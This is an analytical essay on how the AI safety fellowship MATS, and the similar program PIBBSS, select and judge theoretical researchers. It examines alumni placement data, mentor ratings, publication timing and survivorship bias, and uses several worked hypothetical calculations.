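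Later job moves and differences in how jobs were coded seem the most likely explanations, perhaps along with some non-response. The comment gave no headcount, date or definitions, so an outsider can't separate these effects. MATS probably could, by applying its 2026 categories to the jobs that the first 156 alumni held in mid-2024. If the ratio for the 72 survey respondents were still near 56:1, coding would not be the explanation. Comparing the respondents with the other 84 alumni would then show the effect of non-response, and comparing alumni's jobs in 2024 and 2026 would show who had moved.

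### Finding theorists in profiles

Theorists and experimentalists both fall on the safety side of an 8:1 count. Employer is an unreliable way to separate them because organisations change. For example, counting everyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a theorist could misclassify new employees, who may well be working on policy. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, said MIRI's present position is that there isn't time for much research and that the priority is a global treaty.

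Other employers do both theoretical and experimental work. Kidd's examples of alumni who connect the two include founders of Timaeus and Simplex, and a profile that gives only the company's name doesn't show which kind of work an employee does. Employees of large labs are even harder to classify. Wu worked with the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research, before he joined OpenAI, and the word "alignment" in his title could refer to either kind of work.

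People also change the kind of research they do. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, recalls in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he interned at the Future of Humanity Institute "doing AI safety theory stuff". He found it "kind of useless impact wise", and went on to empirical work and then interpretability. An analyst could not have told from the institute's name that he was doing theory, and one who knew would have counted him as a theorist shortly before he switched to empirical work.

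Counts based on public profiles are most likely to miss theorists without an employer. Someone living on a grant may have no LinkedIn profile, or one that still lists the fellowship as the last entry, which looks the same as the profile of someone who has left the field. People at companies have more reason to keep their profiles current because recruiters read them. Suppose ten of the 73 PIBBSS alumni (14%) were independent theorists, and an analyst found profiles for 31 alumni, including only two of the ten. Independent theorists would then appear to be 6% of the alumni.

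An analyst who relies on public profiles will miss some alumni, and as with survey replies, this could make a doctorate look like a better predictor than it is. Theorists with doctorates are more likely to have a university post and a department page that describes their research, so the analyst would be more likely to find them.

A better method would be to look at the papers alumni write. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another part of the unsigned 2026 analysis, uses a tracker of paper and citation counts for fellows in cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. The tracker has 584 entries, more than the 446 fellows MATS had counted by the end of 2025, presumably because fellows who stayed for an extension appear more than once. If MATS already looks up each fellow's papers, someone would only have to read the abstracts and mark which papers are theory.

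This would take perhaps two weeks for a few hundred fellows, and it would still miss some theorists, especially those who publish little or post their ideas on forums. Kidd said that MATS's public research database contains only published papers, that the forum posts are on LessWrong under a MATS tag, and that fellows have produced much more than appears in either place.

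## What placements, publications and mentor ratings measure when the aim is theory

Reading alumni's papers would show which of them do theory, but not how well. Programs judge quality mostly by job placements, publications and mentor ratings. In November 2025, two people who know MATS well argued about whether its fellows were getting better or worse, and much of the argument was about what these measures capture.

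### The exchange between Kidd and Habryka

In his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd claimed that the field gives researchers too much status compared with people who start and run organisations. He remarked in the comments that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. This astonished Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He thought it "very very obvious" that the median participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts, and wrote that half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of a program. He allowed that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows, but thought they would contribute less to the field.

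In a reply posted by 16 November, Kidd said that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It had accepted all the mentors who applied in 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. He said that mentor ratings, placements and scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, had "consistently increased", although he had no plots ready. He suggested that Habryka was really noticing a shift among mentors and research agendas from theory towards experiments.

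The acceptance rates are the weakest part of Kidd's case. Habryka was worried about people who learn to meet the criteria of a prestigious program, and one would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more of them applied. If MATS chose fellows by a coding test alone and a thousand more programmers applied, the acceptance rate would fall and the fellows' average coding score would rise, but philosophers who code moderately well would lose their places. When another commenter pressed him, Kidd agreed that the rates weren't evidence of quality by themselves.

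Habryka was more interested in the ratings and wondered whether MATS had plotted them separately for each mentor. He guessed that the average had risen because more mentors wanted machine-learning skill and little else, and MATS had become good at supplying it. He blamed the job market. The companies that hire machine-learning researchers have the most money, and their jobs are among the best paid and most prestigious anywhere, so a program that leads to those jobs will attract people who want them. Organisations that treat MATS as a hiring pipeline will also press it to supply what he called "line-worker talent", even if the field needs leaders.

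Kidd then conceded that Habryka's reading of the ratings was "basically correct". More and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, usually in machine learning, and he considered this a strength. There is a good case for his view. MATS asks a committee of experts to choose the mentors, and the mentors choose the fellows, so the program doesn't depend on its own staff's opinion of which research matters. Kidd also observed that most of the technical mentors Habryka admires look for research ability and think strategic judgement can be learned on the job. If experiments are the most useful work at present, being better at them makes someone a better fellow. Habryka agreed that people can often learn judgement at work, but he was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't already care about the danger.

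Neither of them was describing theorists in particular. Habryka was judging fellows by their concern about AI and their grasp of strategy, and someone could lack both and still prove excellent theorems. Another MATS mentor in the same thread didn't see concern about catastrophe as the main thing to look for in technical researchers, and preferred people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. Few fellows seemed to want that, and a large majority of the projects at the latest poster session had looked "shallow" to this mentor, at least on a quick skim.

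The mentor put this down partly to incentives. Even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking, a project that outsiders can easily recognise as an achievement does more for the fellows' careers. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly thinking about AI safety, which produced some blog posts and probably encouraged deeper thinking later. For the most recent cohort, the mentor therefore picked people who seemed happy to do the same without feeling much pressure to produce anything.

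Kidd's best reply to this was to someone else, who suspected that fellows skipped strategy workshops because they were competing for extension funding. He pointed out that 75% of all fellows in the last program had received an extension, so the pressure might not be that large. But an extension only postpones the search for a job, and employers will still want to see results. An applicant without coding skills described the same problem. They had found it "incredibly difficult" to find a mentor with room for just thinking about intelligence, and had been unsure about applying at all. Alumni figures don't include people who decide not to apply for this reason.

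### Whether the ratings rose

*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned analysis from May 2026, gives mentor ratings out of 10 for four cohorts, from summer 2024 (6.0) to winter 2026 (9.0):

| Cohort | Number of ratings | Mean | Median | Share at 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 7.25 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 7.25 | 25% |
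| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 7.50 | 40% |

According to the analysis, the ratings were "remarkably stable", with no clear jump in quality. Kidd made his claim before Cohort 9.0 started. Ratings did not rise across the three cohorts before 9.0, and the highest ratings came after his claim.

That later increase may be real. A gap as large as the one between 22% and 40% would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it compares the lowest of four cohorts with the highest and treats ratings from the same mentor as independent. Another caveat, noted in the analysis, is that MATS used different evaluation forms in different cohorts. Still, the analysis's summary gives the share rated 8 or higher as "around 25–35%", which excludes both the first and last cohorts and so hides the only sign of a trend.

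Kidd could be right about the ratings even though the table shows no rise up to 8.0. He was describing a four-year period, and the increase could have happened before summer 2024. He was also describing technical ability, while the table averages scores for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. If the first two had risen by half a point and the last two had fallen by half a point, the average would have stayed the same, and both Kidd and Habryka would have been right. A fellow's four scores tend to be correlated, but their averages could still move in different directions between cohorts. Mentors may also judge fellows against other recent fellows, in which case the average would stay near 7.3 whether the cohorts improved or declined.

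Habryka's question about individual mentors matters because a change in the mix of mentors can change the average rating on its own. Suppose theory mentors give an average of 7.0 and empirical mentors 7.6, perhaps because experiments produce more visible results in a summer. With 40% of fellows in theory, the overall average is 7.36. If theory's share then drops to 10% and the fellows in both groups get slightly worse, lowering each group's average by 0.1, the overall average still rises to 7.44. MATS could check for this by comparing each returning mentor's ratings with that mentor's earlier ones.

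A rating also shows how a fellow performed under supervision. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. He reported that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. This is a serious limitation for theory, because much of a theorist's value may lie in choosing a question that their mentor wouldn't have chosen.

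### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS distinguishes three types of contributor, based on its survey of 31 leaders and hiring managers, published in 2024. Connectors link theory with experiments, Iterators extend existing lines of research, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. When Kidd said that MATS was getting better at placing researchers, he added that they were predominantly Iterators. Relatively few MATS alumni have taken Amplifier roles. Kidd told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that Amplifiers understand enough of the technical work to read papers but do less research themselves.

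Using these types, Kidd said that the share of fellows who were strong Connectors seemed to have fallen, but that their number had generally grown because the program was larger and MATS deliberately picked a varied set of mentors. He gave no counts, but this is arithmetically possible. MATS had 60 fellows in summer 2023 and 98 in summer 2025, so the share of Connectors could have dropped by almost two-fifths without reducing their number.

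Habryka doubted that the types were real or tracked "much of the important dimensions". To test this, two people who know the same fellows could sort them independently and see how often they agree. Neither Habryka nor Kidd cited such a test. Teichman's impression from his interviews was that the types had held up well, but he also said that labs were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator. The types could still be useful for describing vacancies even if they describe people poorly.

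The Iterator and Connector categories fit theorists especially badly. A mathematician who spends a year proving the next theorem in someone else's framework works much like an Iterator, but without experiments. A theorist who starts a framework that nobody can yet test resembles a Connector, but without the link to experiments. So even an accurate count of Connectors would not measure the number of theorists.

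The types matter more because of a forecast about demand. Kidd thought AI would increasingly replace or supplement Iterators, and that there might be "a surge in Connectors" once AI agents could help test theoretical ideas. Teichman's interviewees said their organisations strongly preferred Iterators at the time, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would take over more of the everyday experimental work.

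One reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up and what would happen if the jobs for Connectors never appeared. Teichman replied that he hadn't formally assessed this, and suggested checking again in two years. Employers presumably know something about their own future needs, but an organisation can come to value new ideas more without hiring more people to produce them. If the forecast is right, data on where alumni worked in 2025 will be a poor guide for choosing fellows who will look for jobs in 2028.

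### Jobs that depend on vacancies

A placement requires an employer with an opening, and theory has few openings. Teichman said that most organisations are founded by one Connector-type person with a new agenda, while everyone else iterates. A 20-person organisation of this kind would have 19 jobs for Iterators and one for a Connector, which the founder already holds.

Suppose ten good theorists finish a fellowship in a year when employers have three openings for theorists. At most 30% of them can get one, however well the program chose or trained them. Suppose also that experimentalists are so scarce that even mediocre ones find jobs. A program that compared the two placement rates might decide to admit fewer theorists, even though the difference reflected only the job market. If a funder then paid for seven more theory posts, the theorists' placement rate could rise to 100% without any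 of them becoming a better theorist.

Placement could still help rank theorists if the three jobs went to the best of the ten. But Teichman found that employers rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a strong reference from a colleague they trust, which is more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. This is sensible when a bad hire is costly. But a job offer then often reflects the mentor's opinion, so a program that treats a high rating and a good placement as separate signs of ability may be counting one judgement twice.

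MATS's idea of a good placement is similarly circular. Kidd told Haimes that MATS can decide which organisations are best by drawing on the committee that selects its mentors. If that committee undervalued some branch of theory, the branch would get fewer mentors, and the jobs of alumni who worked in it would also count for less.

In the 2025 thread, Kidd estimated that 22% of all alumni did AI safety work at for-profit companies. With 80% of alumni in the field, the other 58% must have been at non-profits, universities or public bodies, or living on grants. Theorists are probably more common in that 58%, but the estimate doesn't break it down further. Kidd also said that about 10% of alumni had founded something. A theorist may have to found an organisation to get a job in a topic that has no employer.

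People can agree on where an alumnus works and still disagree about whether the placement is a success, and a placement rate can't resolve that disagreement. Kidd wants more people working on safety at Anthropic, and so counts an alumnus who joins its safety team as a success. Habryka doubts that progress on safety would have been any different if the people doing applied safety work at such companies had never worked there, and might think the same capable person could have done something more useful.

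### Publications and slow work

Publication counts don't depend on vacancies, but they do depend on how fast a field moves. Suppose experimentalists finish three papers a year on average and equally able theorists finish one, with the papers arriving at random times. At an average of r papers a year, the chance of having at least one after t years is 1 − e^(−rt), which gives these shares:

| Time since the program | Experimentalists with a paper | Theorists with a paper |
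|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 39% |
| 1 year | 95% | 63% |
| 3 years | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Judged by whether they have published at all, theorists look half as successful as experimentalists after six months. After three years that gap has almost closed, so waiting largely corrects this measure, but experimentalists still have three times as many papers. Citation counts have a related problem, because a paper in a small field has fewer people to cite it. Kidd told Haimes that citations are a good measure of academic impact, and they may be when the papers are on similar topics.

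As in the 2025 survey, the newest alumni had published least. The unsigned analysis found a publication for only 14% of cohort 9.0. Among alumni of the fifth to eighth cohorts, about 59% of those who left after the main program had published, compared with 75% of those who stayed for the extension. The extension gives people more time, but it also goes to fellows who have already impressed someone, so the difference reflects both extra time and selection. Slow theorists, who would gain most from the extra months, would have the least work to show when they apply for them.

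Publications also affect who gets in. According to The Cognitive Revolution, MATS in practice requires applicants to have some tangible research output. If fellows with earlier papers then publish more, that doesn't prove the requirement works. In the example above, experimentalists would have more papers than equally able theorists both before and after the program, so earlier papers would predict later ones even if they were unrelated to ability. Comparing theorists only with other theorists avoids this problem.

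### When a few people produce most of the value

Placement and publication rates count every fellow equally. After the summer 2023 program, which had 60 fellows, someone on the MATS team found it plausible that the top one to five were responsible for most of the program's impact, and said that MATS wanted to investigate this further. If so, about 8% of the fellows at most accounted for most of the impact.

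If this is right, a headcount can favour the wrong admission rule. Suppose an ordinary fellow who stays in the field is worth 1 and an exceptional one adds 50. A cautious rule produces 48 ordinary placements per cohort and one exceptional fellow every two cohorts, so its average value per cohort is 48 + 25 = 73. A riskier rule produces 36 ordinary placements per cohort and three exceptional fellows every two cohorts, so its average is 36 + 75 = 111. The riskier rule produces about 50% more value, but its placement rate is a quarter lower.

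A program that compared these two rules by counting exceptional fellows would need about 15 cohorts under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At three cohorts a year, that would take ten years, plus the years it takes to recognise who was exceptional.

Averages could also hide a change in the spread of ability. Simon Lermen, a fellow in both 4.0 (summer 2023) and 8.0 (summer 2025), thought quality had gone down slightly. A few people in 4.0 had impressed him a lot, and he saw fewer like them in 8.0, but 4.0 had also had more people he considered very incompetent. If this one person's memory of two cohorts is accurate, selection may have become better at avoiding bad fellows and worse at finding outstanding ones, which could leave the mean rating unchanged while the program lost much of its value. A scale that stops at 10 makes such a change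 harder to see. One mentor said after the 2023 program that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, which left little room to show that someone else was far better.

Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks "the best people" rather than those who would gain most from the program. He described the best people as the ones MATS can move fastest into leading research and building the field. This makes sense if time is short and mentors are scarce. But it makes speed part of the definition of talent, so a theorist who needs five years to produce something important would rank low, even if everyone could foresee the result.

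Kidd is aware that these measures have limits, and told Haimes that it was still hard to see what would have happened otherwise. Elsewhere, he has argued that most of the value of AI safety work lies in reducing existential risk, which nobody can observe directly in the near term, and that "near-term proxies might be highly misleading". He also mentioned a more promising measure to Haimes: expert advisers would compare research papers in pairs, and their choices would be used to rank the papers, much as chess players are ranked by the results of their games. MATS has asked advisers for their favourite papers, but has not yet carried out the full ranking.

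This method could suit theory well if theorists compared theory papers a few years after publication. It would put slow work at less of a disadvantage, and it doesn't depend on job vacancies. But the result would depend heavily on the choice of judges. One commenter, Jeremy, accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment in favour of "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, both of whom he thought did important research, and that the selection committee's advice and feedback from past fellows had informed the decision. Jeremy accepted that he had meant those two and later praised how well MATS is run, but he still didn't think deferring to a committee was a good excuse. Kidd admitted that choosing a committee necessarily brings in some bias.

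MATS could find out how much the choice of judges matters by asking two panels with different views, perhaps one chosen by Kidd and one by Habryka, to name the alumni who have done the best theoretical work. If both panels named mostly the same people, MATS would have an outcome worth comparing with those people's original applications. If they didn't, the two sides would have to agree on which theory is good before they could use alumni to learn how to select theorists.

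## MATS fellows who worked on theory

Naming MATS's best theorists would first require a list of the alumni who did any theory. MATS's published figures give only a rough idea of how many did.

### Theory's share of each cohort

MATS began as a program for theorists. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a trial whose stated goal was to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. Each participant finished by distilling and expanding an earlier piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post. SERI (2022) announced six mentors for the following summer and still described the purpose of mentoring as learning to do alignment theory. The winter list from SERI (2022) had 17 mentors, three of them well known for agent foundations: John Wentworth, Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy.

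Counting theory mentors after that requires a definition. The one used here is MATS's "AI agency" track, one of five tracks into which it sorted its mentors for winter 2024–25. The track covered agent foundations, cooperative AI (how agents with different goals can avoid conflict), value learning (how an AI could work out what people want) and shard theory (an account of how training gives a system its values). For the earlier rounds, the mentor figures below come from applying the same definition to the published lists, based on what each mentor was best known for at the time. These are judgement calls, and someone else might classify one or two mentors differently.

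| Round | People who applied to mentor | Mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 2 of 6 announced | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | 10 of 17 announced | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | – | About 3 of 23 | About 5 of 63 (agent foundations only) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 15 of 87 | 6 of 38 | 10 of 77 |

The announced lists were not final. Richard Ngo, one of the 17 in winter 2022–23, took no fellows beyond the training phase. Even the count for winter 2023–24 is uncertain, because MATS gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. (It names 23.)

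Theory's share of mentors clearly fell during 2023. A critic would have to reject eight of the ten names counted as theory mentors in winter 2022–23 to bring that winter's share down to the next winter's. The number of agent foundations mentors fell from three to one.

It is unclear whether theory's share of fellows rose or fell after that. In a comment under the winter 2023–24 retrospective, Kidd put 8% of fellows in agent foundations and 3% in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. His categories add up to 90%, and some of the remaining 10% were probably in cooperative AI, which had at least two mentors that winter. The figure comparable to the 13% of a year later could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 18%.

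The agency category also misses some theory because it leaves out Hubinger, whose early fellows wrote conceptual papers, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory and mentored in winter 2023–24.

Mentor applications are relevant to the dispute about why MATS turned towards experiments. Theory was a small part of the winter 2024–25 cohort mainly because few theorists applied to mentor. MATS accepted 40% of the agency researchers who applied to mentor, compared with 44% of all mentor applicants, 29% of interpretability researchers and 61% of those in oversight and control. The theorists it accepted as mentors also took slightly fewer fellows each, averaging 1.7 against 2.1 for other mentors.

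The acceptance rate doesn't show that MATS judged theorists well. Only one of its 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, and every application but one had at least three reviewers, so most of the ratings for a proposed agent foundations stream came from people outside that field. MATS tried to correct for this by giving extra weight to specialists' ratings in neglected areas and accepting some mentors with middling scores for variety. Still, a theorist who expected poor ratings might not have applied, and so would be missing from the 87.

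### The Theory track in summer 2026

The unsigned analysis of MATS applications breaks down the summer 2026 numbers by the tracks applicants ticked. Applicants could tick several, so the last two columns overlap.

| Stage | All applicants | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 600 | 1,592 |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 229 | 638 |
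| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 75 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 36 | 107 |

Ticking Theory made little difference to an applicant's chances of an offer. About 5.2% of those who ticked it got one, compared with 6.4% of those who ticked Empirical. Theory applicants had the higher pass rate at only one of the four stages in the table, although the commentary beside it says they did at most stages. That was the third stage, where streams ranked 33% of the Theory applicants who reached it and 23% of the Empirical ones.

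At the last step, everyone whom a stream had ranked but who got no offer went on the waitlist. Of the 63 people on it, 39 (62%) had ticked Theory, compared with 29% of those with offers. Theory streams may have had few places and ranked more people than they could take, or people who ticked both tracks may have tended to come low on the lists of empirical streams. If the first explanation is right, theory mentors had about twice as many acceptable applicants as places. They would then most want alumni data to help them choose between people who have already passed every test, which is harder than telling strong applicants from weak ones.

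The 36 offers mean that at most 36 people could have entered theory streams that summer, assuming streams took only people who had ticked their track. At least 17 of the 36 had also ticked Empirical. The track also covers much more than its name suggests. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS describes the Theory track's methods as "largely paper, pen, and proof", but Abram Demski's is the only stream listed there whose description calls it agent foundations. The others include the Alignment Research Center's stream, Lee Sharkey's on methods for taking neural networks apart, one on the moral status of AI systems and one on securing AI agents. The Future of Life Foundation also has a stream, on human reasoning, for which it usually wants people who can build software.

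If about ten fellows a round work on theory, as in winter 2024–25, three rounds a year bring in about 30. Telling a 10% success rate from a 20% rate takes about 400 people, even if the predictor splits them evenly. MATS would need more than 13 years to admit that many theory fellows.

### Five careers

MATS's homepage has testimonials from 13 alumni, three of whom did theoretical work during or soon after the program.

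Johannes Treutlein worked with Hubinger in summer 2022, when Hubinger was at MIRI. They and others wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, about whether people could safely get useful work from an AI that only makes predictions. At a 2023 conference, Treutlein published a follow-up about forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose, though, that a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the official forecast is 0%, and that the chance rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point in the forecast. Only a forecast of 40% is still accurate once people have heard it. Under a standard proper rule, the penalty is the square of the error, which averages 0.24 for a forecast of 40%. A forecast of 0% has an average penalty of only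 0.20, so the rule gives a better score to a dishonest forecast.

After MATS, Treutlein started a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic on alignment stress-testing, which means looking for ways the company's safety methods could fail. This work is probably mostly experimental, so an analyst who would have called him a theorist in 2023 might well not do so today.

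Thomas Larsen was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism before MATS "because I liked math". (Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's theory of how an agent should reason when none of the hypotheses it can represent is exactly right.) He says he had no view of his own then about which parts of alignment mattered. He worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Soares the following winter, wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety, and continued his MATS research at MIRI. He left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. He no longer works on theory, but as a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund he has some say in whether other theorists get funding. The fund paid for 30 fellows of the winter 2023–24 cohort to continue their research.

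Jesse Hoogland joined Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI in winter 2022–23. During the program he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train. This led to developmental interpretability, a research agenda that draws on singular learning theory. He now runs Timaeus, an organisation that pursues this agenda. A year after starting as a fellow, he was a MATS mentor. Applicants to the singular learning theory stream in the autumn 2026 Theory track are referred to Timaeus's reading list and warned to expect machine-learning experiments.

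Matthew Farr's work has remained the most purely conceptual of the five, though he is also the most recent fellow. According to *Matthew Farr*, his profile on the MATS website, he was a fellow in summer 2024 under Sahil K, formerly of MIRI, and Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute. He is still developing the research he began there on "substrate-flexible risk", roughly the danger that an AI system's harmful behaviour won't stay tied to the mechanisms researchers know how to inspect. He wants to work out what this implies for interpretability.

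Kidd described the fifth career, that of MATS alumnus Peter Barnett, in comments under the winter 2023–24 retrospective. Barnett did what Kidd called "empirical agent foundations" at MIRI. Kidd wrote that he would have been excited to see this work continue there, and named four other people who had been doing it. By then, as MIRI changed direction, Barnett had moved to technical governance, which is technical work that helps governments and others regulate AI. MIRI's change of direction ended the theoretical work of five people there, as many as were in the agent foundations group of that winter's MATS cohort. Barnett's move is therefore not evidence that he was unsuited to theory.

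Some anonymous replies to MATS's 2024 survey are harder still to classify. One graduate student planned to keep applying game theory and decision theory to AI safety, which is clearly conceptual research. Another respondent was doing experimental work for a theoretical purpose, trying to decompose neural networks in the hope that this would let research on agent foundations "start properly". The respondent who would otherwise have spent more time on coding thought that this wouldn't have been useful for the Alignment Research Center anyway, and judged that the time lost to coding was about equal to the time saved on agent foundations.

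### Why these careers give no rule for admission

The profiles omit almost everything an admissions committee would have known. For Treutlein, Hoogland and Farr, MATS lists no degree, job or publication from before the program. For Larsen, it lists only a hobby. The same homepage mentions Marius Hobbhahn's doctorate in machine learning and Joseph Bloom's double degree in computational biology and statistics, but it presents neither as a theorist.

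An analyst could fill these gaps from CVs. Suppose it then turned out that four of the five had studied mathematics. This would still not show that MATS should prefer mathematicians. Let T mean that a fellow became a theorist, and X that the fellow had studied mathematics. Then

odds of T given X = odds of T × P(X given T) / P(X given not T).

Suppose one in five fellows from the theory streams becomes a theorist, and 80% of those who do had studied mathematics. If 80% of the other fellows had studied it too, a fellow with a mathematics degree still has a 20% chance of becoming a theorist. If only 20% of the others had, that chance is 50%. Case histories of theorists can at best show what share of theorists had studied mathematics. The share among the others has to come from fellows who tried theory and ended up doing something else, and programs rarely write profiles of them.

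Their absence creates survivorship bias, the error of judging only from people who stayed or succeeded. Larsen and Barnett both left theory, but they don't correct this bias, because they stayed in AI safety and did well enough there for MATS or its director to mention them by name. A fellow who spent a summer on infra-Bayesianism, proved nothing and went back to a software job gets no such mention, but may have started with the same love of mathematics as Larsen.

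If between 8% and 13% of the 446 fellows up to the end of 2025 worked on theory, that makes 36 to 58 people. The total would be higher if theory had a larger share of the early cohorts, as their mentor lists suggest. The five careers would then be about a tenth of the total, and they aren't a random sample, because MATS picked three of them for an advertisement.

MATS recognised the same bias when it used alumni to set its stipend. Before winter 2023–24 it asked alumni the lowest stipend they would have accepted, and they said $2,160 a month on average. MATS noted that the survey missed anyone who hadn't joined because the stipend was too low. It still cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more fellows, and it had heard of one person whom the lower rate put off. This was reasonable because the saving was certain and MATS could check whether applications got worse.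 A theory mentor who admits only people resembling past successes has no similar check, because the people turned away leave no research to compare.

In 2022 SERI wrote that mentor time was scarce and that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant", and MATS quoted the sentence two years later. Theory mentors could be very strict in choosing fellows. In winter 2023–24, David Dalrymple, who worked on provable safety, asked applicants for their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that mixes continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. The question presumably favoured applicants who already knew that part of mathematics. His fellows' later careers can't show whether an applicant who had to look the term up would have done as well.

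It is also hard to separate the fellow's qualities from the mentor's in these cases. Treutlein and Hoogland both worked under Hubinger, who may have been good at spotting talent, good at teaching or well placed to help people afterwards. Treutlein credits MATS with matching him to Hubinger and helping him join projects that would otherwise have been harder to get into. If he is right, another applicant with the same CV and a less connected mentor might have had a different career.

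MATS tells Theory applicants that its strong applicants have had backgrounds in formal philosophy, economic theory, mathematics, or the theoretical side of physics or computer science. It says background matters less than a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally in writing that mentors can read. This advice is sensible, and mentors who have read many applications may well be right, but the list of disciplines describes only the applicants whom mentors judged strong. Weak applicants may have come from the same departments in the same proportions.

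Hoogland's career shows that useful theoretical agendas can come from fellows who weren't admitted to theory streams. He entered a stream on deception and found his subject there. One case can't show how often fellows in his position find a new subject, or whether anything in his application pointed to it.

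## Reports from PIBBSS and other programs for conceptual researchers

Roughly a tenth of each recent MATS cohort has worked on theory. In the first PIBBSS fellowship, in summer 2022, more than half of the fellows did, so PIBBSS should provide better evidence about how to choose theorists. Its organisers published a retrospective on each of their first three rounds. PIBBSS can also be usefully compared with Refine, a short-lived incubator for conceptual researchers only, and AI Safety Camp, which takes theorists along with many other people.

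### Three summers at PIBBSS

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Research experience | Mostly graduate level, with some juniors | About 3 years more on average | Higher again |
| Shared workplace | Optional office in Prague | 6 weeks in Prague | 3 months in London |
| Fellows on conceptual projects | About 11 | About 9 | About 4 |

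The 2022 fellows included about five philosophers, four people from physics and complex systems, four brain scientists and three biologists. The last row of the table uses the organisers' own categories for that year. About five fellows worked on agent foundations, four on the alignment of complex systems and two on digital minds. PIBBSS described all three areas as work on the conceptual foundations of intelligent systems.

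The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from applying the same criterion to the organisers' project summaries, and someone else could easily classify two or three fellows differently. In 2023, I counted Cecilia Wood's study of agents that can rewrite their own goals and Tom Ringstrom's mathematical model of deceptive planning as conceptual. I didn't count Matthew Lutz, who ran experiments on groups of language models, or Gabriel Weil, whose project was an argument about liability law.

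In 2024, the four conceptual fellows were Wache, Mateusz Bagiński, Euan McLean and Yevgeny Liokumovich. Bagiński analysed concepts of mind and agency, McLean worked out how one might look for consciousness in language models, and Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics, worked on singular learning theory. Five fellows, including Clarke, studied AI models or how they train, mostly by experiment. Two projects fell between conceptual and empirical work, and the twelfth fellow was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. So about half of the 2024 work was empirical.

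Theory's share of projects fell below its 2022 level, but two or three more conceptual projects would have prevented this, so the fall means little by itself. However, PIBBSS also noticed more work on present-day AI systems than in 2023, and planned a better balance between technical and theoretical work for 2025.

The organisers included the remark about a "70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability in the 2024 retrospective's opening summary. They praised Wache for her rigour, her clarity and how quickly her work became publishable, but quoted nobody who ranked it against other theory. Still, they don't seem to have undervalued theorists, since they highlighted the results of three of the four conceptual fellows, compared with three of the other eight.

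### What the organisers counted as success

After the first round, PIBBSS estimated that "at least 6–10" of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on a promising line of research and that at least 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk. (It is unclear whether "at least 6–10" means at least six or at least ten.) PIBBSS also thought the fellowship had made a real difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Some of the 12 had changed careers or taken jobs, but PIBBSS didn't say how many.

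PIBBSS listed outcomes for its 2023 fellows but didn't say how many fellows had each one. Fellows had published relevant work, taught university courses on AI safety, joined organisations such as Apart, entered another training program or stayed on as PIBBSS affiliates, who get longer-term research support. The organisers believed the program had brought more people into the field than in 2022, but they gave no figure to compare with that year's 12. For 2024, they reported that six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. Because the measure changed each year, readers can't tell whether later cohorts did better.

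In 2022, projects on conceptual foundations made progress more consistently than projects on aligning machine-learning systems, and about half of them gained momentum. The organisers thought this was because a philosopher or complex-systems scientist already shares much of the vocabulary of agent foundations, while an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning first has to work out which parts of the analogy between evolution and deep learning hold. This explanation is believable, and it suggests that theorists from other fields can start on agent foundations fairly quickly.

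The numbers are too imprecise to show whether the theorists had a very large advantage or none. Half of the 11 conceptual fellows is five or six people. If six to ten fellows made progress overall, and the organisers meant the same thing by "progress" and "momentum", then between zero and five of the other nine fellows made progress too.

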